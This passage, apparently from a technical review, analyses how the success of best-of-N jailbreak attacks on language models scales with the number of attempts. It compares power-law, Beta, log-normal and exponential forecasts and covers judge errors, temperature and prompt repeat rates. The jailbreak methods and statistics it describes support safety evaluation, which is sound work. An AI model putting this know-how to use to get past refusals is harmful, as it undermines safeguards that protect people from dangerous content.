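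Schaeffer and colleagues worked through several other distributions of p. If p is spread evenly above a minimum greater than zero, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially, because no request has a chance of success below that minimum. If p follows a beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1, the power law's exponent equals the parameter that controls the curve near zero. The other parameter affects only the constant that multiplies the power law.

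*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, restates the theorem and adds the case where the density vanishes faster than any power of p near zero. The failure rate then falls faster than any power of N. The set may still contain requests with very small p, but too few to produce a power law.

The easy requests have almost no influence on the curve at large numbers of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that learning whether p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.25 or 0.75 adds little or no information about success after many attempts. Even with p = 0.25, the chance of 100 failures in a row is less than one in a trillion.

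All the exponents fitted to the text attack are below 0.5. When b is less than 1, p^(b−1) grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the theorem implies that requests are most concentrated at the hardest end. Hughes and colleagues also found, roughly in line with this, that the number of attempts before the first success was spread approximately evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many requests first succeeded between attempts 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. A perfectly even spread would require a density proportional to 1/p. With b = 0.3, the density is proportional to 1/p^0.7, which is fairly similar over a limited range.

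The two differ in the long run, however. A density proportional to 1/p can't extend to zero, because the total share of requests would be infinite. It has to stop at some smallest p, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the failure rate then eventually declines exponentially.

### The test on HarmBench and the exception

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated p for each of the 159 HarmBench requests on each model. For the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the estimates had the expected tail of very small values, with a shape close to a power law. The fitted curve had to end well below p = 1, because in most of the data even the easiest requests had a p of only about 0.01 or 0.1.

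The researchers then calculated the exponent in two ways, from the distribution of p and from the straight line through the success rates. The two estimates agreed closely for the mathematics problems but less well for the jailbreaks. The researchers suspect the poorer agreement comes from how the original team collected the jailbreak data. The attack ran in batches of 60 attempts and stopped after a success, whereas the researchers' method assumes a fixed number of independent attempts for each request.

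Llama 3 8B was the exception, as its −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that its distribution of p had no tail of very hard requests. They explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts. As in the last row of the three-request example, no harder requests remained to slow the decline.

Hughes and colleagues report a success rate of 94% for this model, which seems to contradict the claim that every request succeeded, but the 94% is probably the rate after manual review. The automatic judge had probably flagged an answer to every request, and reviewers then rejected about ten of them. If so, the missing tail is partly due to the judge's mistakes, and some requests may have been harder than assumed in the analysis.

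The exception makes the explanation more convincing, because the explanation covers both the models that follow a power law and the one that doesn't. The agreement between the two exponents is weaker support, since both come from the same recorded attempts. The basic argument depends little on either result. If attempts at each request are independent and have a constant chance of success, only differences between requests can make the average fall as a power law.

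The exact shape of the tail is harder to establish. A request that fails 10,000 times might have p = 0.00005, or a p a thousand times smaller, or no chance of success at all. The theorem concerns what happens as p approaches zero, where the data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that a larger test set doesn't solve this problem. In the evaluations they studied, the evaluator makes a fixed number of attempts at each task and records how many tasks had no successes, how many had one, and so on. They constructed two collections of tasks that produce identical records with 64 attempts per task. In one, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the failure rate falls as a power law. In the other, p takes only a limited number of carefully chosen values, and the failure rate eventually falls exponentially.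 Adding more tasks would never reveal the difference, but making more attempts at each task could. The claim that the failure rate keeps following a power law therefore rests partly on an assumption about requests whose success rates are too low to measure.

### What the exponent describes

The value of b depends on the distribution of p, which depends on the requests, the attack and the judge as well as on the model. So b does not measure only how well a model resists persistent attackers. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values are "not universal constants" and may change if the set of requests changes.

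In the three-request example, removing the hardest request lowers the average failure rate after 1,000 attempts from 0.12 to 0.00002, with no change to the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear in published results partly because people who build test sets deliberately include requests of varying difficulty. They also suspect selection bias, since researchers pay more attention to results that form a clean pattern.

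How fast the success rate grows also depends on the attack. Feng and colleagues tested different attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with the same requests and judge, and their success rates grew at different speeds. Changing the set of augmentations in a best-of-N attack can also change p for every request in the test set.

Biroli's results depended on the judge. With a lenient judge, even the hardest of the 400 prompts succeeded within 1,000 attempts. With a stricter judge, some prompts had still not succeeded after 10,000 attempts, and Biroli estimated that the exponential decline would begin only at about 20,000. Biroli also disputes that b stays constant when the model, requests, attack and judge are all the same.

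A comparison of two models on the same test is still informative if it uses both a and b. Suppose better safety training divides every p by ten. When p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of p and N, so the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. The line on the logarithmic graph moves to the right but keeps its slope, so b stays the same and a is multiplied by 10^b, or about 1.9 if b is 0.28.

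The differences between the 2024 models partly fit this description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate passed 30% within 50 attempts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's took about 1,000 to reach the same level. The fitted values of a differ more than those of b. Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have been harder to attack across most of the test set, rather than only on a few requests.

Training that affects only the easy requests, by contrast, would lower the attack's success rate in a short test but leave the hardest requests as they were, and those determine how often the attack still fails after many thousands of attempts. A developer who looked only at the first hundred attempts could therefore mistake delayed successes for lasting protection.

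## How well small tests predict large attacks, and where the power law bends

A developer can save money by using a smaller test to predict how a model would withstand 10,000 attempts per request. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of their text attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro at about $340 for 1,000 attempts per request and $3,400 for 10,000. If success grows along a known curve, the developer can fit that curve to the smaller test's results and extend it. The accuracy of the forecast depends on the choice of curve, and researchers have since proposed several that are hard to tell apart over the first hundred attempts but diverge after that.

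### Forecasts from the first 1,000 attempts

To test their power law, Hughes and colleagues simulated runs of 1,000 attempts per request, fitted −log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b) to each run, and extended the fit to the largest N they had tried, 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The forecasts missed the observed success rate by an average of 4.6 percentage points overall, with average errors of 4.4 points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech.

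These errors look small partly because most of the successes had already happened by N = 1,000. On the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the success rate with text rose by an average of about 15 points between N = 1,000 and N = 10,000. A forecast of no further growth would have been off by about 15 points, and the power law removed roughly two thirds of that error. On GPT-4o, the power law missed 5.0 points of a 14.3-point rise.

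The forecasts were also consistently too low where the attack ended with a high success rate, though they were accurate where it ended with a low one, as it did with images on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues attribute the underestimates partly to how they simulated the runs. They reshuffled recorded attempts, so a request whose 1,000 recorded attempts had all failed also failed in every simulated run, as if its probability p of success on a single attempt were zero. A request with p = 0.0005 has a 61% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row, but it will very probably succeed within 10,000 attempts.

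To correct for this, the researchers assigned a small p to each request without a success, drawn at random between the lowest p estimated for any successful request and a value about 30 times lower. They had chosen the width of this range so that short and long runs on GPT-4o-mini would agree. The error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With images, however, the new forecasts were 32 points too high on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points too high on Gemini 1.5 Pro, roughly double the true success rates. Most requests on those two models had not succeeded, so the forecasts rested mainly on the assigned values.

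A short test shows that some requests are hard but not how hard, and the later successes come from those requests. Any forecasting method therefore has to assume something about how hard they are.

### Fitting the distribution of p instead of the curve

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the curve at large N depends on how p is distributed among the hardest requests, so they proposed estimating that distribution first and calculating the curve from it.

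A short test can't measure a per-attempt success probability p much below one divided by the number of attempts, but it can count the requests in that range. If 60 of 159 requests have no success after 1,000 attempts, about 38% of the distribution should lie below roughly 0.001, though the individual values of p remain unknown. The researchers choose a family of distributions, such as a rescaled Beta distribution, and divide it into steps as fine as the number of attempts allows. They then find the parameters that best explain all the counts, including the 60 zeros. The other 99 requests show how quickly the density rises or falls as p approaches zero, and the fitted distribution extends that trend below the measurable range.

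On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the success rates. It needed between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the samples to do as well, and it remained accurate even when the fitted family was not the one that had generated the data. But Schaeffer and colleagues built the synthetic data to follow a power law, so this test can't show that a real attack has a fixed exponent, only that the method finds one efficiently when it exists.

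### SABER: a forecast from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues turned the same idea into a short formula, which they call SABER. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The parameter α controls the shape near p = 0, where the hardest requests are. Averaging the chance of N failures over this distribution gives an exact failure rate:

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+N)]

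When N is large, Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) is very close to N^(−α), so the failure rate is approximately a constant times N^(−α). The constant, Γ(α+β)/Γ(β), is the same at every N. It cancels when the failure rate at N is divided by the failure rate at a smaller number of attempts, n:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

A tester needs only the measured ASR@n and an estimate of α. Feng and colleagues estimate α by counting the successes among n attempts at each request and finding the α and β that make those counts most likely. Unlike an attacker, the tester must keep going after the first success, because the fit depends on whether a request succeeds once or 40 times in 100 attempts.

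For example, if the success rate is 60% after 100 attempts, the failure rate is 40%. With α = 0.4, a tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the failure rate by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40, which brings it to 16%. With α = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.63 and the failure rate falls only to 25%.

| Attempts per request | Success rate, α = 0.4 | Success rate, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 60% | 60% |
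| 1,000 | 84% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 84% |
| Attempts needed for 95% | about 18,000 | about 3.3 million |

A small α therefore means slow growth. Feng and colleagues write at one point that it means fast growth, but their formula gives the opposite. The last row of the table also shows how sensitive the forecast is to α. If two testers measured the same success rate but one put α at 0.2 and the other at 0.4, their estimates of how many attempts an attacker needs would differ by a factor of about 180.

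Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 HarmBench requests across twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method that takes each request's observed share of successes as its true p.

The naive method is a weak baseline. A request with at least one success in 100 attempts gets an estimated p of at least 0.01, which makes success within 1,000 attempts practically certain, while a request with no success gets p = 0 and is predicted never to succeed. The naive forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost exactly the success rate observed at 100. Its error of 12.04 points is the average growth in success rate between 100 and 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted about six sevenths of that growth, which is still a good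 result for a test one tenth the size.

SABER was less accurate on random changes to letters and capitals, the attack closest to the original form of best-of-N jailbreaking. Its errors were about 1 point on Llama 3.1 8B but 3.2 or 6.1 points on GPT-4.1-mini, depending on the judge. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and only two were too high, so SABER usually erred in the same direction as the original power-law forecasts.

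The test set can be fairly small. When Feng and colleagues fitted the distribution to 80 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.1, and with 40 requests it was 2.9. They also derived a confidence interval for the forecast from the uncertainty in α. The interval accounts for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative, but it assumes a Beta distribution, so it will be too narrow if the distribution has another shape.

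The ranking of two attacks can depend on N because their exponents can differ. On GPT-4.1-mini, random augmentation started behind the attacker trained to write jailbreak endings but overtook it by attempt 15. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, random augmentation's failure rate fell with an exponent of about 0.49, compared with 0.17 for the trained attacker. The trained attacker succeeded quickly on some requests but rarely succeeded on many of the others. A developer who compared the attacks on a single attempt each would have prepared for the one that is less dangerous over many attempts.

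*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the SABER model to a composed attack, which combines jailbreak techniques, with 100 attempts per request. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded. No single Beta distribution fit all the requests, so the analysis treated a share of them as having a per-attempt success probability p of exactly zero and fitted a Beta distribution to the rest.

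This change matters far more for a forecast than for the fit. In the example of a 60% success rate after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, if half of the remaining requests can never succeed, the success rate reaches about 77% after 10,000 attempts instead of 94%, and it can never pass 80%. The two forecasts differ this much even though they agree exactly at 100 attempts.

### An exponential term for strong attacks

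Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found attacks for which the failure rate fell faster than a power law, and they added a factor to describe it:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

C, ν and μ are constants, and ν serves as the power law's exponent. When μ is zero, the last factor is 1 and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law.

The new factor comes from the safest case in the collection, where a case is a request together with anything else that affects the model's answer. Let e^(−μ) be the highest probability of a safe answer that any case has, or that cases come arbitrarily close to. If cases come arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, this probability is 1 and μ is zero. If even the safest case sometimes draws a harmful answer, μ is greater than zero, and the probability that a case gives only safe answers in N attempts is at most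 e^(−μN). Factoring e^(−μN) out of the average over cases leaves a second factor, which depends on how many cases are close to the safest one. Halder and colleagues assume that the share of cases within a small relative distance ε of the maximum probability is proportional to ε^ν, which makes the second factor a power law in N.

When μ is small, it nearly equals the safest case's p. If the safest case has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer per attempt, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would hardly notice this factor, but it would dominate the result at 10,000.

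Halder and colleagues sampled many answers to plain harmful requests and to requests with added text that an automated search had designed to defeat refusals. They tested open-weight, instruction-trained Llama and OLMo models on sets including AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Mistral-7B, another open model, served as judge. Without the added text, or when its effect was weak, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law. When its effect was strong, the exponential factor appeared.

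Whether results departed from the power law depended on the attack's strength relative to the model. The added text bent results markedly away from the power law on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, but they stayed close to it on a stronger OpenAI model, which Halder and colleagues label GPT-Turbo-4.5. If the same holds for random changes to spelling, which are a weak attack on each attempt, a well-trained model should follow a power law over a long range. The bend should come sooner for weak models, or when an attacker combines random changes with a stronger technique. This extrapolates from their result, because they counted sampled answers and did not draw a fresh alteration for each attempt.

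They also offer an idealized model of why this happens. In this model, possible answers are strings of two symbols, grouped into clusters, and some of the most probable clusters count as unsafe. An attack shifts probability toward the unsafe clusters. Some requests remain almost perfectly safe after a mild shift, but none do after a strong one. The model reproduces both kinds of curve, so the explanation is at least consistent. However, the model is much simpler than a real language model, and other mechanisms that raise the smallest p would produce the same bend.

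### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli disputes both the fixed exponent and the exponential term. Using a model of how augmentations and temperature affect each request, Biroli argues that p follows a log-normal distribution across requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Very hard requests still exist under this distribution, but they become scarce faster than under any power law.

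The effect appears in a hypothetical test set where the median p is 0.01 and about two thirds of requests have a p between 0.001 and 0.1. The failure rate after N attempts is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N, which can be read off the bell curve.

| N | Share of requests with p below 1/N | Exponent over the next tenfold increase in N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 0.84 |
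| 10,000 | 2.3% | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.13% | |

Successive tenfold increases in attempts divide the failure rate by about 3, then 7, then 17, so the exponent keeps rising. Biroli derives that at large N the exponent grows in proportion to log N divided by σ², where σ is the standard deviation of log p. If the requests differ widely in difficulty, σ is large and the exponent rises so slowly that the change may not be visible within a few hundred attempts.

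Biroli measured the exponent directly by making 10,000 attempts at each of 400 AdvBench requests. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 by the time N was in the hundreds.

Part of that rise would occur even if the original formula were exactly right, because Biroli measured the exponent of the failure rate, not of −log(ASR). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted values of a and b imply a failure-rate exponent of 0.06 at N = 2, 0.20 at N = 100 and 0.28 at N = 10,000. The exponent keeps rising toward b, which is 0.31, but can't exceed it. The evidence against the original formula is therefore how high the exponent gets after the point where it should have leveled off, according to a curve fitted to the early attempts.

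The rise in the exponent is clearer for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the larger of the two models with 10,000 attempts. Under the stricter of two judges, the exponent was 0.13 at N = 30, 0.24 at 100, 0.37 at 300, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. The original power law, fitted to the first 100 attempts, allows only a rise from 0.13 to 0.28. Biroli's curve gives 0.13, 0.23, 0.34, 0.48 and 0.63, all close to the measured values. No single request accounted for more than half of the failure rate anywhere in this range, so one exceptionally hard request can't explain the rise.

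The two models differ because p varies more for the 7B model. Biroli estimated σ at 0.55 for the 3B model and 1.76 for the 7B model under the more lenient judge, so one standard deviation changes p by a factor of about 1.7 for the 3B model and nearly 6 for the 7B model. The predicted growth of the exponent is about ten times faster for the 3B model.

However, the spread can change with the attack, even on the same model. When Biroli halved the strength of the random changes on the 3B model, σ rose from about 0.5 to 1.6. The requests differed more in difficulty under the weaker attack, so its curve should bend more gently. This would explain why one researcher sees a nearly straight line and another sees a strong bend, without either making a mistake.

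Biroli attributes the exponential stretch, which began at about N = 111 on the 3B model, to the hardest request in the test set, as in the three-request example. The judge's mistakes also contributed. Of the answers to the twenty hardest requests, Biroli read 97 that only the lenient judge had flagged as harmful, and found that two were. The point at which even the hardest request seemed to succeed therefore depended largely on when the judge had wrongly flagged at least one answer to every request.

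### Predicting 10,000 attempts

Biroli compared three curves by fitting each to results from 100 augmented prompts per request and extending it to 10,000. The table shows the typical factor by which each curve's forecast of the failure rate was off between N = 100 and N = 10,000. These factors are converted from average errors in the logarithm of the failure rate, and a factor of 1 would be a perfect forecast.

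| Model and judge | Biroli's curve | Feng and colleagues' Beta curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, lenient judge | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, strict judge | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lenient judge | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, strict judge | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Biroli's curve was the most accurate in every row, but how much this matters depends on the failure rate. On the 7B model with the strict judge, 25 of the 400 requests, or 6%, had not succeeded after 10,000 attempts. A forecast that was too high by a factor of 1.7 would have been about 11%. On the 3B model with the lenient judge, the curves separated only after the failure rate had dropped below 0.1%, which is less than half a request in a set of 400. In practice, the factor of 20 there is the difference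 between almost every request succeeding and every one succeeding.

A curve with five adjustable numbers can fit more shapes than a curve with two, so a close fit is less surprising. Biroli checked for overfitting by fitting the curve to a random half of the requests and predicting the results for the other half. With the stricter ways of counting successes, its predictions were off by factors of 1.05 to 1.2, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the Beta curve, so overfitting alone is unlikely to explain the advantage.

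A second test used the 200 standard HarmBench requests on the 3B model, with 1,950 attempts at each. With the lenient judge, Biroli's curve was off by a factor of 1.3, the Beta curve by 1.5 and the power law by 6. With the two stricter ways of counting, 86 of the 200 requests never succeeded under one and 135 under the other. Every method then came within about 10% of the observed failure rate, because almost any smooth curve will predict an attack that makes so little progress.

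To fit the curves, Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 augmented prompts, or 30,000 answers per request, to predict an attack that needs at most 10,000. The experiment is a good test of which curve has the right shape. It is much weaker evidence on whether a developer could get the same accuracy from 100 ordinary attempts, the setting in which Feng and colleagues tested SABER.

The range of systems is also narrow. Biroli studied small open models and ran the 10,000-attempt test only on the two Qwen models, both times using random noise inside the model instead of altered spelling. Biroli also tried the original letter changes on the 3B model, and p was again consistent with a log-normal distribution, with a σ of 1.25. But that run used 100 augmented prompts for each of 100 requests, so the curve's long-range forecasts have not been tested on the attack that outsiders can carry out.

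### Which disagreements the data can settle

The dispute is partly about what "large N" means. On a fixed test set where every request can succeed, the failure rate must eventually fall exponentially, whatever curve it follows at first.

For an unlimited supply of requests, the outcome depends on whether harder ones keep appearing. The power law and the log-normal curve both assume that harder requests keep appearing, but in different proportions. A value of μ above zero means that every possible request has at least some minimum chance of success, which limits how hard requests can get. An exponential stretch on a finite test set can't establish that such a minimum exists.

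Larger test sets could separate these explanations. If the exponential stretch starts later whenever researchers add requests, the size of the set causes it, but if the starting point stops moving, a true minimum becomes more plausible. Biroli found that the starting point moved in experiments with random noise, but the strong attacks that Halder and colleagues used may behave differently. Their observation that these attacks bend the curve fits both explanations, since an attack that makes every request easier also makes the hardest one succeed sooner.

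On the two Qwen models, the exponent rises before that point. The evidence from the commercial models of 2024 is less clear. The success rates that Hughes and colleagues published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a failure-rate exponent of 0.18 between 50 and 250 attempts, 0.21 between 250 and 1,000, and 0.23 between 1,000 and 10,000. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 0.22, 0.34 and 0.35. The original formula also produces a gentle rise, so these figures are no reason to abandon it. A steeper rise is also possible, because the judge's false alarms ended some attacks early and lowered the success rate at large N.

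Both the original power law and SABER tended to predict too little success, which may be a further sign that the true exponent rises, since a fixed exponent would then give forecasts that are too low. Other causes could contribute, including the zero probabilities in the simulated runs. For a developer, the direction of the error matters more than its source, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The published tests support extending a short test about tenfold, with an error of a few points and probably more success than predicted. There is much less support for extending it a hundredfold with a fixed exponent.

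### Whether every request eventually succeeds

Hughes and colleagues wrote that their trends indicate the attack "may eventually jailbreak any target request", and added that confirming this would require tests at much larger N. The power law, Beta, log-normal and exponential curves can't confirm it, because they all reach 100% success in the limit by assuming that no requests, or a negligible share, have p equal to zero. A curve that allows for such requests, like the one in *Depth, Not Breadth*, has a ceiling below 100%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also fits a curve that levels off, but it plots success against the attacker's computing power instead of the number of attempts.

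In the longest runs, 39 of the 400 requests on the 3B model and 43 on the 7B model never succeeded in 10,000 attempts when Biroli required both judges to agree. For those requests, p could be very small or exactly zero.

p is never zero if the model gives every possible text some probability, the condition that Brown and colleagues described for problem-solving. That condition fails if the provider discards the least likely words before each draw, which is a common setting. Even where it holds, p may be too small to matter. At p = 10^(−12), an attacker making one attempt per second would wait about 32,000 years on average for the first success.

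## Rare prompts and rare samples: separating the two sources of success

To separate input rarity (unusual prompts) from sampling rarity (lucky draws of words), researchers have sent the same prompt many times, set the temperature to zero, and examined the model's internal state before it answers. On the commercial models of 2024, success seems to be rare mainly because promising prompts are hard to find, though even a promising prompt fails more often than it works.

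### Prompts and answers as separate budgets

Suppose an attacker sends N augmented prompts for one request and samples M answers to each. Every augmented prompt has its own probability p of drawing a harmful answer, so it fails M times in a row with probability (1 − p)^M. Averaging this over all possible augmentations gives the chance that a randomly drawn prompt yields nothing. The attack fails only if all N prompts yield nothing, so

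P(at least one success) = 1 − [average over augmentations of (1 − p)^M]^N

Biroli averages this formula over requests to get the success rate for a whole test set. When M is 1, the formula reduces to the one for the ordinary attack, which depends only on the average p.

For larger M, the average p is no longer enough to calculate the chance of success. Suppose one augmentation in 30 has p = 0.3 and the rest never work, so the average p is 0.01. The table shows three ways to divide 100 attempts.

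| Prompts (N) | Answers to each (M) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 10 | 28% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

In the middle row, a promising prompt fails ten times in a row with probability 0.7^10, or 0.028. A random prompt therefore fails all ten times with probability 29/30 + 0.028/30 = 0.968, and ten random prompts all do so with probability 0.72. In the last row, the attacker has one chance in 30 of drawing a promising prompt. A hundred answers to a promising prompt will almost certainly include a success, but repeated sampling doesn't help with the other 29 prompts.

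Each new prompt has a 1% chance of working on its first try, but every failure makes it more likely that the prompt is one of the useless ones. The chance that the same prompt works on the next try falls to 0.7% after one failure and to 0.03% after ten.

The same holds for any mix of probabilities because (1 − p)^M is a convex function of p, meaning that its curve bends upward. The average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average, so

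average of (1 − p)^M ≥ (1 − average p)^M

The left side is the chance that one prompt fails M times, and the right side is the chance that M fresh prompts fail once each. For the same number of attempts, reusing a prompt therefore never succeeds more often than drawing fresh ones. The two sides are equal only if every augmentation has the same p, in which case all three rows of the table would show 63%. The loss from reusing prompts thus measures how much the augmentations differ in p.

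However, attempts don't always take the same amount of compute. Someone running a model on their own hardware can process a prompt once and reuse that work for further answers, and Biroli calculates that sampling a handful of answers per prompt is then most efficient.

### Resampling the original request

Hughes and colleagues compared 500 augmented attempts per request with 500 answers to the unaltered request, all at temperature 1. With text, the augmented attempts reached a success rate of about 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 times the rate from plain resampling, which implies a resampling rate of roughly 3%. They reached about 67% on GPT-4o and 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both 3.5 times the resampling rates, which implies resampling rates of roughly 19% and 7%.

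The paper's discussion of this test swaps the success rates of Claude and GPT-4o, as shown by its cost table, which lists 56.6% for Claude and 66.0% for GPT-4o after 500 attempts. The implied rates for plain resampling assume that the multiples belong with the percentages. If they belong with the names as printed, the implied rates for Claude and GPT-4o roughly trade places.

With speech, augmentation raised the success rate threefold on GPT-4o and 4.75-fold on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With images, resampling without augmentation never succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper reports a 56% success rate for the augmented image attack on that model after 500 attempts, which can't be right, since the rate was only 33% after 7,200 attempts.

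Plain resampling sometimes worked, so sampling rarity alone accounts for some successes. Augmentation clearly adds a lot, but the test doesn't show that it helps because the augmentations vary. Safety training mostly uses requests in ordinary spelling, so the model may simply refuse the original wording most firmly. If every augmented copy had the same chance of success, higher than the original's, the results would look just like these. Comparing one augmented copy sent 500 times with 500 different copies sent once each would separate the two explanations.

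Biroli reports that Hughes and colleagues also tried sampling several answers per prompt and found no gain in efficiency. This result fits the convexity argument but doesn't show how much efficiency was lost.

### Turning the temperature down to zero

At temperature 0, an attack can succeed only if the model's greedy answer to some augmented prompt is harmful. When Hughes and colleagues reran the text attack at this setting with 10,000 attempts per request, the success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other models in between. For most of the requests that succeed at temperature 1, random augmentation evidently finds at least one prompt whose greedy answer is harmful.

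"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" calls the loss in success from sampling at temperature 0 instead of 1 surprisingly small. But success grows slowly at large N, so a modest loss in percentage points can mean that the attack needs many more attempts. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 10,000 attempts at temperature 0 reached a success rate of about 22%, which the attack at temperature 1 passed in fewer than 500 attempts. Random sampling therefore made the attack more than twenty times as efficient on that model. On Claude 3 Opus, it made the attack only about 1.3 times as efficient, because the attack at temperature 1 needed nearly 8,000 attempts to match 10,000 at temperature 0.

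Rounding differences remain at temperature 0, but Hughes and colleagues judged them to be a minor factor. When they sent the unaltered text requests 500 times at temperature 0, the success rate stayed flat on every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

When the researchers reran the speech attack with 1,200 attempts, its success rate fell more at temperature 0 than those of the text and image attacks. They suspect that speech models filter their input heavily, which would weaken the effect of the augmentations and make success depend more on random sampling.

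### How often a successful prompt works again

To see whether the attack finds reliable prompts, Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had already drawn a harmful answer and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, the prompts worked again about 30% of the time with text and 25% with images. For speech, they sent each recording to Gemini 1.5 Flash 200 times, and the recordings worked 15% of the time on average. The table gives the results for text.

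| Model | Repeat rate, temperature 1 | Repeat rate, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The columns average 28.6% and 32.8%. The original table's caption gives 32% and 47%, which don't match the table's entries and greatly overstate the effect of temperature.

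The meaning of a 30% repeat rate depends on how p varies among the augmentations of one request. The attack selects prompts that succeed, which favors those with a high p. If two equally common kinds of augmentation have p = 0.2 and p = 0.01, the first will supply twenty times as many successful prompts as the second.

In general, if f(p) is the density of p over all augmentations and E[p] is its average, the density among successful prompts is p·f(p)/E[p]. Each of these prompts works again with probability p, so the expected repeat rate is

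∫ p · (p·f(p)/E[p]) dp = E[p²]/E[p]

Since E[p²] equals E[p]² plus the variance of p, the repeat rate E[p²]/E[p] can also be written as E[p] + Var(p)/E[p]. If success depended only on luck in sampling, all augmentations would have the same p, the variance would be zero, and the repeat rate would equal the average p. If success depended only on the prompt, p would always be 0 or 1, so p² would equal p and the repeat rate would be 1. In the example with one promising augmentation in 30, E[p²] is 0.003 and E[p] is 0.01, so the repeat rate is 30%, which is the success probability of the promising prompts.

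The average p is therefore the right baseline for the repeat rates. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about half of the requests that ever succeeded did so within 100 attempts, which suggests a typical average p of around 1%, against a repeat rate of 46%. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, reaching half of the eventual successes took more than 500 attempts, which suggests an average p of around 0.1%, against a repeat rate of 15%. These comparisons are rough because the repeat rate is an average over requests, while the estimate of p is for a typical request. Even so, a prompt that had succeeded once was roughly fifty times as likely to work as a random one on Claude, and roughly a hundred times as likely on Gemini.

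Hughes and colleagues concluded that the attack works by "exploiting system randomness rather than discovering reliable harmful patterns". The prompts are unreliable, since most repeats failed, but the repeat rates would have been around 1% or less if the attack relied only on random sampling. Suppose, as a simplification, that every augmentation is either promising or useless. An average p of 0.001 and a repeat rate of 15% then mean that one augmentation in 150 is promising and that a promising one works about one time in seven, so most of the difficulty is in finding a promising prompt.

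The repeat rates at temperature 0 support a similar conclusion. At that setting, most prompts worked either every time or never, so an average repeat rate of 33% means that the model's greedy answer was harmful for roughly a third of the successful prompts. The other two thirds had succeeded at least partly through lucky sampling. On the two Claude models, about half of the successful prompts fell into each group.

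Judge errors can distort the repeat rate in either direction. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, while one augmentation in 300 works 30% of the time and the rest never work. About half of the first successes will then be false alarms. The real successes repeat 30% of the time and the false alarms almost never, so the measured average falls to about 15%. The speech results show a similar pattern, with a mean repeat rate of 15% but a median of only about 2%. False alarms could explain this, but so could a few fairly reliable recordings among many weak ones.

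A judge can also repeat the same mistake on one prompt, which raises the repeat rate. In Biroli's experiments on a small Qwen model, about 1% of the augmentations for one set of requests pushed the model's internal state far outside its normal range. The more lenient of two judges flagged 65% of the answers to these prompts as harmful, while the stricter one flagged 0.4%. A repeat test using only the lenient judge would have counted these prompts as reliable jailbreaks.

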